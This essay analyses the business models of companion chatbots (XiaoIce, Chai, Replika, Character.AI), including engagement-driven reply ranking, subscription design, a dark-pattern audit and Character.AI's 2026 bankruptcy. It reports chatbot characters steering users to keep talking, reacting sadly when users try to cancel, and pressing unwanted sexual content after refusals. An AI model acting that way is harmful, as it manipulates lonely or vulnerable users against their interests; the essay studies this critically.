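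The long averaging period also allowed Microsoft to add features that made conversations shorter. XiaoIce could report the weather, dim the lights and help book concert tickets, and a user who gets an answer quickly has less reason to keep typing. Zhou and colleagues argue that such help makes users trust the chatbot more as a companion and strengthens their bond with it in the long run. Their figures are compatible with this, since average session length stayed at 23 turns from 2016 to 2018 while the number of users grew from 150 million to 660 million. But during that period Microsoft also launched XiaoIce in India and Indonesia and added spoken conversations, so the helpful skills may have had little to do with the growth.

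In a more direct test on the Chinese social network Weibo, Microsoft added software to XiaoIce that estimated users' moods and interests and adapted the replies to them. Session length did not change significantly, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many users XiaoIce would have gained without the software, so the tenfold rise probably overstates the software's effect.

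### How XiaoIce chose what to say

XiaoIce chose its replies on two levels. The upper level picked the kind of conversation from among casual chat, talk about a particular subject such as music, and some 230 special skills. The lower level then picked the reply. In one conversation, a man who was nervous about a singing competition at work got sympathy, then talk about a pop star, then a song, and finally an offer to tell him when concert tickets went on sale.

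Zhou and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making choices one after another. At each step the system takes an action based on its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole sequence. For XiaoIce, the state was the conversation so far, the actions were skills and replies, and the reward was more turns. Engineers used the model mainly as a guide to the design. They wrote many of the rules by hand and trained the other parts separately, and Zhou and colleagues say nobody had yet shown that optimising everything together would work better.

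Some parts of XiaoIce were clearly built to prolong conversations. When a user's replies suggested fading interest, such as "OK", "I see" or "go on", one program proposed a new topic. In a month-long test, it added half a turn to the average casual conversation. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the nervous singer said he was bored and then that he was going to bed. XiaoIce brought up a song by the pop star, and the conversation continued.

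Another part ranked possible replies, and Microsoft trained it on examples that people had scored from 0 to 2. A reply that would probably end the conversation scored 0, an acceptable one that would keep it going scored 1, and an empathetic one that would "drive the conversation" scored 2. For a user with a stomach ache, the advice that exercise is healthy scored 0. Asking whether the user had been drinking hot water, a common Chinese home remedy, scored 1. "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2.

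This scale makes it impossible to separate the experience economy from the attention economy. A top-scoring reply was supposed to both delight the user and keep them talking, so the ranker could not learn that a delightful reply might be a good place to end the conversation.

Zhou and colleagues warned that very long conversations might leave users addicted to a personality more perfect than any human's. The longest text conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, over 7,151 turns. They limited each session to 30 minutes to force people to take breaks, so the firm cared about more than the number of turns.

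"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" contains little about money. Businesses used XiaoIce's technology for their own characters and customer service, and the Japanese version sent people grocery coupons when something they said suggested they needed a product. People acted on these coupons at a much higher rate than on offers from coupon markets or advertising campaigns. This is close to selling attention, with the conversation used to choose what to advertise. Microsoft turned XiaoIce into a separate company in 2020.

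### How Chai trained a model to pick replies

Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, used to run an algorithmic trading firm. In *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, a 2025 Latent Space interview, he recalls that hardly anyone used the chatbots he built to give people the news or suggest recipes. Then his sister made a therapist chatbot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it. Beauchamp concluded that people wanted to talk to something like a person, and he began using Instagram as his model instead of Google.

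In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai tuned its replies. They assumed that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They wrote that companies ultimately wanted to raise 30-day retention, but measuring it takes 30 days, so they needed a measure they could get from a conversation straight away.

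They began with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made it dull. They then labelled millions of its replies as good (1) or bad (0) according to what the user did next. They tried two signals. Under the continuation signal, a reply was good if the user sent a certain number of further messages, usually two. Under the other, a reply was good unless the user pressed a button to get a new one.

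Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each consisting of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. The user rejects the fourth reply, carries on after getting a new one, and leaves after the tenth.

| Reply | What the user does next | User kept talking | User did not reject it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Writes back | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Asks for a new reply, then carries on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
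| 5–8 | Writes back at least twice more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Writes back once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two signals rate replies 4, 9 and 10 differently. The continuation signal rates a reply as good even if the user disliked it enough to replace it, because the conversation continued. It also rates the last reply as bad. If the tenth reply was a kind "good night" to somebody who had to be up at six, the continuation signal counts it as a failure and the rejection signal counts it as a success. Researchers later tested how Chai's characters respond when users say goodbye.

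Irvine and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, a second and much smaller model that scores replies. Given a reply and the conversation before it, the reward model estimates the probability that the label would be 1. It used only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, roughly 200 words, and doubling that length did not help.

When a user sent a message, GPT-J generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent only the one with the highest score. GPT-J itself did not change. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but generating the extra replies cost money and took time. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so Chai stayed with four.

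Each tenfold increase in labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5.

Chai also asked users to rate about one reply in twenty, and 84% of the rated replies got the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to pick four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained to avoid one- and two-star replies increased it by about 10%. Four-star ratings were apparently too common to help much in lengthening conversations, although OpenAI later used a similar signal, users' thumbs-up ratings, to train GPT-4o.

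### Longer conversations or more returning users

Chai tested each reward model by randomly assigning users to a version of the app with or without it and comparing the length of their conversations over at least 12 hours. Normally, only a reward model that beat the previous record for conversation length went on to a retention test, in which Chai followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days.

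For one experiment, Irvine and colleagues ran the 30-day test on three reward models at once. They had trained one on continuation, one on rejection and one on both signals together. A fourth group of new users got replies without any reward model. Users could switch between characters, but the same system wrote the replies for all of them. These were the changes compared with the fourth group:

| What the reward model favoured | Conversation length | Share of replies rejected | Users still active on day 30 |
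|---|---|---|---|
| Replies after which users kept talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Replies that users did not reject | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Replies that met both conditions | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The percentages are relative. If conversations without a reward model averaged 20 messages and 100 out of every 1,000 new users were still there on day 30, training on continuation would raise those figures to nearly 25 messages and 112 users. Training on rejection would give fewer than 21 messages but 125 users.

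So the reward model that lengthened conversations by only 3.6% produced about twice the gain in retention. Chai's usual screening would have rejected it because that increase was far below the record, and Irvine and colleagues would not have learned that it brought more people back.

The abstract of their paper obscures this by reporting that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. But the group with the 30% rise had conversations that were only 16.8% longer.

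The difference between the continuation and rejection signals is probably real. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. If these margins are standard errors, which Irvine and colleagues don't specify, the 12.6-point gap between the two signals is about twice its standard error. The 5.6-point gap between rejection and the combined signal could easily be chance. The paper also reads like a draft in places, with an "X" where some results should be, and it comes from a company testing its own product.

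The measure of length has a blind spot too. Half of the conversations on Chai on one day in October 2022 had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations can swing an average like that, so Irvine and colleagues left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. The rejection signal might have lengthened the very long ones without their noticing. (The same problem could affect XiaoIce's average of 23, since Zhou and colleagues don't mention leaving out the marathon sessions.)

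It is less clear why the rejection signal brought more people back. Perhaps the continuation signal favours replies that demand an answer, such as a question or a story that breaks off at an exciting point. People respond to these, but they may not enjoy the conversation more or want another one the next day. The rejection signal doesn't penalise replies that bring a conversation to a satisfying end. A simpler explanation, that users returned because they got fewer replies they disliked, doesn't fit the results, because all three reward models reduced rejections by about 8%, and the one trained on continuation reduced them slightly more than the others.

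### Which business would want which signal

A firm that sells attention cares about the total amount of conversation, which depends on how many people come back and how long they talk. If returning users average the same number of conversations in every group, the total on day 30 would be 39% higher with the continuation signal (1.236 × 1.121 = 1.39) and 29% higher with the rejection signal (1.036 × 1.247 = 1.29). A firm choosing between the two should prefer the continuation signal.

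A firm that charges a flat subscription should prefer rejection, because the firm would keep more potential subscribers and spend less on computing for each one. The combined signal did best on both measures, with 52% more conversation and the highest retention, so a firm's decision to use it would not reveal which business it was in.

Chai got a large rise in retention with hardly any rise in conversation length, which counts against treating all engagement as one thing. Critics who say that companion apps maximise engagement usually have long conversations in mind, but these are partly a cost for a subscription business. The result also weakens the prediction that a firm that wants people to return must make it hard for them to leave.

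It is harder to say whether Chai's users returned for an experience or because of an attachment. Pine and Gilmore would expect guests to come back if they enjoyed the last visit, and a reply that the user keeps is at least weak evidence of enjoyment. The attachment account requires a bond with a particular character, and this test gives it little support because a user who switched characters still counted as retained. The reward model was also given too little of the conversation to favour replies that recalled something from last week, so any effect it had on retention mostly did not depend on a shared history.

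But these were new users in their first month, so an attachment that takes half a year to form would not show up. Users who were already attached might return regardless of how the chatbot replied.

XiaoIce's developers, Zhou and colleagues, inferred an emotional bond from long conversations and repeated use, and Chai's developers, Irvine and colleagues, inferred enjoyment from much the same behaviour. Neither group asked users what they remembered of their conversations, whether they would miss the character, or whether their lives were better or worse for having it. Retention doesn't measure any of these, since regular slot machine players also come back, often with little memory of the last session.

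### What Chai measures and sells today

Chai kept length as a goal despite its own result. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) called retention the industry standard but made the average time spent per visiting user their "main objective function". They argued that retention might not match what they really cared about, since good conversations should hold people for longer, an assumption that the 30-day experiment had called into question a year earlier.

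Lu and colleagues picked one of three fairly small models at random to write each of a character's replies. Over 30 days, users spent more time with this mixture than with GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, and more of them came back. Here too, time spent and return visits did not always rise together. Vicuna, one of the three models, lost more users than the mixture at the start but kept a larger share of those who remained, even though people spent hardly more time with it than with the weakest model in the test.

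The mixture of models also poses a problem for the attachment account. If users bond with a consistent personality, changing the model from one message to the next should put them off. It evidently didn't put off new users, perhaps because each model had the others' messages as context and could continue in the same manner. People who had spent a year with a character before the change might have reacted differently.

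By 2025 Chai had largely stopped waiting for retention results. Beauchamp told Latent Space that a 30-day test was "insanely slow". The company showed each new model to 5,000 users, asked them to rate it and had a ranking in about three hours, so it could try 20 to 50 models a day. Ratings measure whether people liked something more directly than message counts do. But they record an immediate reaction, and a three-hour test can't show whether users will want to return a month later.

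The company's more recent work goes beyond choosing between finished replies. CHAI's *AI Post Training* describes using reinforcement learning to change a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. The same page lists a talk by a CHAI researcher on "optimizing for user retention", but it doesn't specify what the new training rewards.

Chai has also added safeguards. In February, CHAI (2026) described a program that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In July, according to CHAI, Beauchamp called the version of the app that Apple was then reviewing the safest yet. The scanning program may catch an emergency, but it can't measure whether an ordinary user is better off for talking to a character every evening.

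Chai earns money from both users and advertisers. In 2022, non-paying users could send at most 70 messages a day, while subscribers could send more. Enough non-paying users reached the limit in a single conversation to produce a spike in Irvine and colleagues' data. A business funded entirely by advertisements would have little reason to cut off its most active users, unless the advertisements did not cover the cost of replying to them.

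By April 2025 Chai had a more expensive subscription called Ultra, and CHAI (2025) reported that it was testing how often to show advertisements when users asked for a new reply. The 2023 reward model had brought people back by favouring replies they would not reject. Asking for a new reply meant rejecting the old one, so each rejection was now also a chance to show an advertisement, and the company could earn advertising revenue from the replies the reward model was designed to avoid.

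CHAI (2026) reports that its revenue had grown quickly, to more than $100 million a year by July 2026, with a staff of around 15. An earlier funding announcement by the company gave annual revenue of $40 million and two million daily users, whose average session had grown from 60 to 90 minutes. That is $20 a year per daily user, or about five and a half cents a day. Assuming one session a day, Chai was earning roughly six hundredths of a cent per minute, compared with the 10 cents Pine calculated for a cinema. Pine would advise a company in that position to offer something worth more per minute. In the announcement, Chai instead boasts that its sessions are longer than those on YouTube and Instagram.

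## Replika: a relationship sold by subscription

Replika is closer than Chai to the business that Pine and Gilmore describe, because its income comes mainly from subscribers who pay for a character's companionship. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, lost her best friend in a car accident in 2015 and started coding a chatbot to replace him. Her company, Luka, launched Replika as a public app in 2017. Kuyda calls it "a therapist, friend and partner all in one" in an interview, *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (Rödder, 2026).

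Replika reported 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers in July 2023, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). Fortune (2024) gave the same figures a year later. The company now claims more than 42 million users, a total that appears to count everyone who has ever signed up.

### What subscribers get

Basic conversation on Replika used to be free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists a subscription at $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could choose whether the character was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and could talk to it by voice or in virtual reality. Romantic roleplay was once free too. When a user complained about the change, the developer replied on Apple's *Replika* page that romance had moved to the paid plan because it was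 "part of a change in relationship 'status'".

The free version has since become more like a sample. According to the price guide *Replika AI Companion*, based on a check of the company's pages on 3 December 2026, free users get around 100 messages, one short voice call and a few selfies from the character. The Plus plan costs $79.99 a year and includes unlimited chat and full memory. Max costs $89.99 and adds call time and selfies. A Plus subscriber pays about 22 cents a day, regardless of how many messages they send.

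Replika therefore passes the admission-fee test more clearly than it did when chat was free. But a theme park sells everyone entry to the same park, whereas Replika has charged extra for closeness. Its Pro plan includes "unblurred messages and photos", according to Replika's help page, so a free user can receive a romantic selfie but not see it properly. A more expensive plan, Ultra, offers "elevated emotional intelligence" and lets users save memories, according to another Replika page. Under the attachment account, a companion firm would build up a shared history with its users, and Replika reserves the best version of that history for subscribers.

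Sources disagree on how many subscribers pay for romance. Kuyda told Rödder that only a small number of people use Replika for romantic relationships. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of roughly half, and in their own two surveys of Replika users, 37% and 49% described the character as a partner. Those surveys recruited people from fan forums, so they may overstate the share, but Kuyda's claim is hard to believe because the company has used romance to sell its plans.

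### The update of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, so characters that used to play along now answered "let's change the subject".

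Luka gave no warning, and PC Gamer found no official notice of the change. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, who had spent three years with a character called Lily Rose. They had declared themselves married in the app. Early that February, the character began rebuffing him. Another user, in a post that Know Your Meme reproduces, felt "a mixture of grief (losing something I cared about) and betrayal". The Decoder reported that some users also felt cheated as customers, saying Replika's own advertisements had promised them erotic chat. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

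Seven weeks after the order, Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* quotes Kuyda telling users what their stories about their Replikas had in common: "its personality was gone, and gone was your unique relationship". New customers did not get the option. If Luka had thought of erotic roleplay simply as entertainment, it would have had every reason to sell it to them too. It restored the feature only for people who already had a character to lose, although fear of regulators could also explain the cut-off date. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025.

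### How researchers measured the grief

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues used the episode to study what Replika meant to its users. They first asked 101 users, recruited on Reddit, to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. The users rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member. They were committed customers, most with monthly subscriptions. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests their ties to other people were unusually weak.

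In another survey, 120 users imagined that their Replika had ceased to exist, and then imagined losing a pet and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. On a scale of 0 to 100, their expected mourning was 64 for Replika, 47 for the brand and 75 for the pet, which was the only loss to score higher than Replika. But Replika and the favourite app both scored 75 for expected disappointment and frustration. People expect to be disappointed when any product they like disappears, and the experience-economy thesis requires only this disappointment, while the attachment account predicts the extra mourning.

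These users were imagining a loss, so De Freitas and colleagues also studied how people reacted to a real one. They collected 12,793 Replika forum posts from January and February 2023 and used software to classify the emotions in them. Before the update, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. The negative share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and the release of an update probably don't explain the change.

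Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Many people were evidently reacting to the loss of a feature they had paid for, which can be explained without a theory of attachment. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. Users expressed sadness in 65 of them, and in 40 they attributed it to losing the character altogether.

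An experiment helps to separate the effect of losing the character from the effect of losing sex with it. Researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update, randomly assigning them to one in which their character stayed the same or one in which it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Expected mourning was 8 out of 100 with no change and 51 with the cold character. The option to go back to the original lowered the figure for the cold character to 39 but, oddly, raised the figure for the unchanged character to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. The scenario did not mention sex, and most participants thought of their character as a friend and did not subscribe. However, the update was imaginary, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

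De Freitas's team later compared the Replika episode with OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025, which ChatGPT users found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, reports the results from 54,861 Reddit posts made in the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The daily counts in the 2024 paper imply a starting point of about 25% for Replika, so the size of that rise is less certain than its direction. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

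The larger rise for Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships. But OpenAI had announced its update in advance, while Luka had said nothing, so surprise may account for some of the difference. Reddit posts are also a poor guide to the average customer, because the people who post about an app tend to be its heaviest users. And a post containing the word "depressed" doesn't show that the writer has clinical depression.

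### Would a closed theme park do this?

Theme parks also upset people when they close rides. Walt Disney World closed Splash Mountain in January 2023, less than two weeks before the Italian order. Fans queued for hours on the last day, and sellers on eBay offered jars of what they said was the ride's water. Pine and Gilmore would call the jars memorabilia. Closing the ride did not take away anyone's memories of it.

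A Replika user who valued the past conversations could also keep those. But many users talked as though the update had spoiled both the past and the future. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, one told a lost character that what remained was "a brain damaged husk Luka keeps alive to lure me back". Users had expected to talk to the same character the next day, but the character that was still there behaved like somebody else.

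People have used similar language about a soft drink, so it doesn't prove a relationship. Kuyda herself compared Replika to that drink, telling Rödder, "There are a lot of colas – but we are the Coca-Cola." When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, a psychiatrist who listened to customers' calls for the company reportedly said that some of them sounded as if they were discussing a death in the family. The company brought the old drink back within three months. People can resent losing anything that is part of their daily lives, so a theme park they visit once a year is a weak comparison. The De Freitas surveys didn't include ratings for the loss of a theme park. The rating for a favourite brand, 47, is a rough substitute, and the 17-point gap between it and Replika is more informative than any single anguished post.

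Users' reactions to improvements are a harder test for the thesis. If companion apps worked like theme restaurants, users would welcome a better version of a character. De Freitas and colleagues randomly divided 302 companion users into three groups. One group imagined an update that made the character much better at understanding language and emotion. They agreed that it would be more capable, yet expected to mourn the old character slightly more (21 out of 100) than the group who imagined no change (14). The third group imagined that the character could now hold thousands of conversations at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 other users, and their expected mourning was 40. The effect of the better language skills is small, and 21 is a low score, but users who saw the app as a theme restaurant would not be expected to mourn more after an improvement.

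Replika's customers seem to have been paying, at least in part, for one character to stay the same, which makes updates a recurring problem for the company. A11y Paradise summarises a 2026 case study by Anna Hollis of an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika, Xander, to a faulty software update after six months. Also in 2026, Luka released Replika 2.0, the first full rebuild of the app, with lifelike avatars, video calls and a new memory system. Pine and Gilmore's advice to engage more of the senses would favour the avatars and calls. On the attachment account, the memory system would matter most, provided that the character was still recognisable after the rebuild.

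Good stagers also plan how an experience ends. Disney, for example, tells people which day will be the last. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied online communities of companion users. They found that how people made sense of losing a character depended partly on how final the loss seemed and how human they thought the character was. They also reported that no platform had deliberately designed an ending.

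### Dark patterns in five companion apps

The 2023 update shows what users feared losing, but little about how companies sell to them from day to day. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined this by going through five apps screen by screen: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130 products, they picked the five with the most users among those focused on simulated relationships with customisable characters.

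In November 2025 a researcher followed the same script in each app on a factory-reset phone. The researcher created an account and a character, tried the free features, bought some of the app's virtual money, subscribed, and went through the steps for cancelling. They also reopened the app after breaks of 4 and 25 hours. Two colleagues independently marked up recordings of the free and paid stages for dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users to the firm's benefit at the users' expense.

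They recorded 87 cases in which an app hid, delayed or misstated information, and 100 in which it skewed or restricted a choice. A typical skewed choice was a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Another 89 cases fitted neither description.

| App | Poor or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other dark patterns | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | Relationship levels; a "diary" of what the character did while the user was away |
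| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | Relationship levels; a gambling game; dozens of notifications a day |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | No levels or shop; extra characters for subscribers |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | A full-screen video advert on opening any chat |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | Relationship levels; a sales pitch when the user tries to view the character's memories |

All five apps had their own currency, which makes real spending harder to track and leaves users with small balances that they can't spend anywhere else. Linky users could spend theirs on random draws of cards of varying rarity, so the comparison with slot machines is fairly literal for this app. HiWaifu's advert, which users could not skip, belongs to the attention economy and is also the sort of interruption that Pine and Gilmore tell firms to remove.

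Replika, Linky and Paradot gave the user's relationship with the character a level, as in a video game. Users raised it through certain actions and gained features such as more "intimacy" with the character. All three apps also gave users currency for opening the app each day. In Replika, the character appeared behind the subscription screen and reacted happily when the user bought it something. Paying thus became a way to do something nice for the friend as well as to get access to it. When a researcher announced plans to cancel, most of the apps' characters reacted with sadness or questions.

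Replika had the most cases, 63, but the range across the apps was narrow (Nomi had the fewest, 50), and the totals do not rank the apps by harm. An app with more screens offers more chances to find a case, and a small "X" counts as much as a misleading price. The annotators also had to decide when ordinary salesmanship became manipulation, and they disagreed about 4 of the 87 cases, 8 of the 100 and 11 of the other 89. Each test covered only a new user who set up a male account and asked for female characters. Rauh and colleagues did not measure how real customers responded, so the audit is evidence of what the firms built, not of whether it worked.

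Even so, the audit fits poorly with the idea of a business that stages an experience and charges openly for it. The apps often didn't reveal that a feature cost money until the user had started using it. Paradot, for example, gave a user a reason to care about the character's memories by showing that it was forming them, then offered an upgrade when the user clicked to see them.

### Can a subscription sell a lasting change?

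Replika's current management says it sells something better than a pleasant conversation. In Replika's *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026), the chief executive, Dmytro Klochko, promises to help users "flourish in real life", with strong relationships, better health and a sense of meaning. The character is meant to follow up on plans and nudge people to contact their friends. This is close to what Pine calls a transformation. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview (2025), Kuyda similarly said that Replika's goal was users' flourishing rather than retention or time in the app. She also wanted to ban advertising in AI companions because it would push firms to maximise engagement.

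Pine suggests tying fees to results, and by that standard Replika's pricing doesn't match its promise. Its plans differ in messages, memory, call time and selfies, and none of the listed prices depends on whether the subscriber has become less lonely. Its daily coins reward people for opening the app, even on days when phoning a friend would have been better for them. Replika collects fees for as long as subscribers stay, while a firm paid to end loneliness would lose a customer each time it succeeded.

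Muldoon and Parke base their critique on this conflict, which they call the engagement–wellbeing paradox. They argue that developers can "profit from prolonging the very loneliness problem they claim to solve". They call it emotional upselling when an app deepens the user's attachment and then charges for more intimacy. They cite Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma. They also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found about 800 complaints of Replika characters introducing unwanted sexual content, sometimes continuing after users told them to stop. With sexual content on the paid plan, an unwanted advance could also promote the subscription.

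The incentive is real but less simple than Muldoon and Parke suggest. Because Luka charges flat fees, it has no obvious reason to want the longest possible conversations. The $299.99 lifetime plan cost as much as about 15 monthly payments or a little over four yearly ones. Once Luka had that money, a lifetime subscriber who recovered and left cost less to serve than one who stayed. Luka has also gained most of its customers through word of mouth, according to De Freitas and colleagues, and people who feel better may recommend the app. Muldoon and Parke accept that a service people value can bring the interests of firm and user together to some extent, and that companions can offer cheap support and relieve loneliness. Their theoretical article explains why a company might prefer lonely customers, but it does not show that Luka keeps them lonely.

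Users have said much in Replika's defence. The company quotes one person from a 2020 study who said that the character "encouraged me to explore feasible means of engaging socially with other people", which is roughly the result a transformation business should want. A reviewer on Apple's App Store had been looking for a diary and found a friend "really interested in me as a person". The company chose the first quotation and fans write many of the reviews, so controlled trials are a better guide to how common such benefits are. Kuyda defends the product more broadly. She told Rödder that the loneliness epidemic came before companion apps, and said of charging users for intimate relationships, "If it helps you feel better – why not?"

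People do pay for many things that make them feel better without curing them of anything. Kuyda compares Replika to a dog or a cat, and the comparison is a good one because pets were the only things in the survey of imagined losses that users expected to mourn more than Replika. A pet food company hasn't failed if its customers still want their dogs after ten years. On this view, Replika does not need to transform anyone, and a subscriber who stays for a decade may simply be content.

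But a pet food company cannot change the dog's personality overnight. Muldoon and Parke also object, more convincingly, that the developer keeps complete control over a relationship in which only the user can get hurt. Users seem aware of this. Kuletskaya (2026), in *Близость по запросу*, a column for the Russian broadcaster Kommersant FM, describes a study of more than 1,000 Reddit discussions about Replika and a survey of 600 Americans who use it. People who found their Replika more caring rated their own well-being higher, but they also worried more that they could not control the relationship.

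## Character.AI: what heavy use costs and earns

Character.AI is a good test of whether more use means more profit, because it had several times as many users as Replika and nearly all of them used it for free. By the company's own count, its users spent about two hours a day on the app, yet the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

Companion firms rarely publish their accounts, so the court papers are some of the best evidence of what heavy use costs and earns.

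### From a billion-dollar start-up to an auction

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. De Freitas is not the Harvard researcher who studied Replika. On its app, people chat with characters that they or other users have made, from film villains to therapists. Investors led by the venture capital firm a16z put in $150 million in 2023, valuing the company at $1 billion, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

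In August 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed the company's technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, calls this a "unique route" to acquiring a start-up, since Google did not take over the app or its millions of users. A later chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said Character.AI had given up the founders' ambition to build artificial general intelligence, according to Futurism. By 2026 the company was describing itself in court as an "entertainment platform".

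Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that many users treated the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a character. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, and other families brought similar cases. The companies settled several of them in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the deaths.

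In October 2025 Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, and over several months it ended their access. Colin Adams, the chief executive during the bankruptcy, said this in a sworn declaration, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. State attorneys general say 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts in the company's records belong to minors, so the change may have affected about a tenth of its American users.

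Character.AI blamed its failure on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. But the causes are hard to separate, because Character.AI had always needed investors to cover its losses, and the lawsuits and regulators scared them away, according to Rijo.

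Character.AI still had $59.4 million in cash, or about seven months of losses, when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Disney had already hired most of the staff. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

The bankruptcy auction took place at the start of December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models. The bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer was three weeks old, and Dupré identifies its backer as Octave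 Advisors, a New York investment firm. Disney will pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

The judge still has to approve both deals, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves them, the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

### Two hours a day, mostly for free

The following monthly figures come from reports of Adams's declaration. Those for computing and pay are averages for January to August 2026.

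| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions (August) | $2.8 million |
| Advertisements (August) | $2.5 million |
| Computing | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss (August) | $8–9 million |

Character.AI was spending about $1.30 on computing for every dollar it took in, which was a big improvement. Its computing costs had fallen from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025, when it also began showing advertisements. Subscriptions had brought in only $0.6 million in January 2024. Even without computing costs, the company would still have lost roughly $1 million to $2 million a month.

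About 12 million people used the app each month. Another court filing put the number of current and past users at 163 million, so more than nine in ten people who had ever used it were no longer active. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* gives an earlier figure of roughly 20 million a month. The age restriction, the advertisements and changes to the characters could all have contributed to the fall, and the two monthly figures may also come from different counting methods.

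The time figure is less certain. Adams gave an average of 120 minutes a day but did not say whether this was before or after teenagers lost access. Yang (2026), in *Character.AI破产启示录*, gives 75 minutes, which is still a long time to spend on one app.

Few of these people paid. Character.AI's standard subscription costs $9.99 a month, so $2.8 million is equivalent to about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. If those subscribers accounted for as much as a quarter of the computing, everyone else used more than $5 million of it a month and brought in at most $2.5 million from advertisers. The average hour from a free user therefore lost money. (Some of the computing presumably went into training models, which does not grow with every message, so an extra hour would have cost somewhat less than the average one.)

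Character.AI mostly failed Pine and Gilmore's admission-fee test, since nearly all its users paid nothing and advertisers supplied almost half its revenue. Its business was closer to the attention-economy model, but without the profit that Meta makes from people's time.

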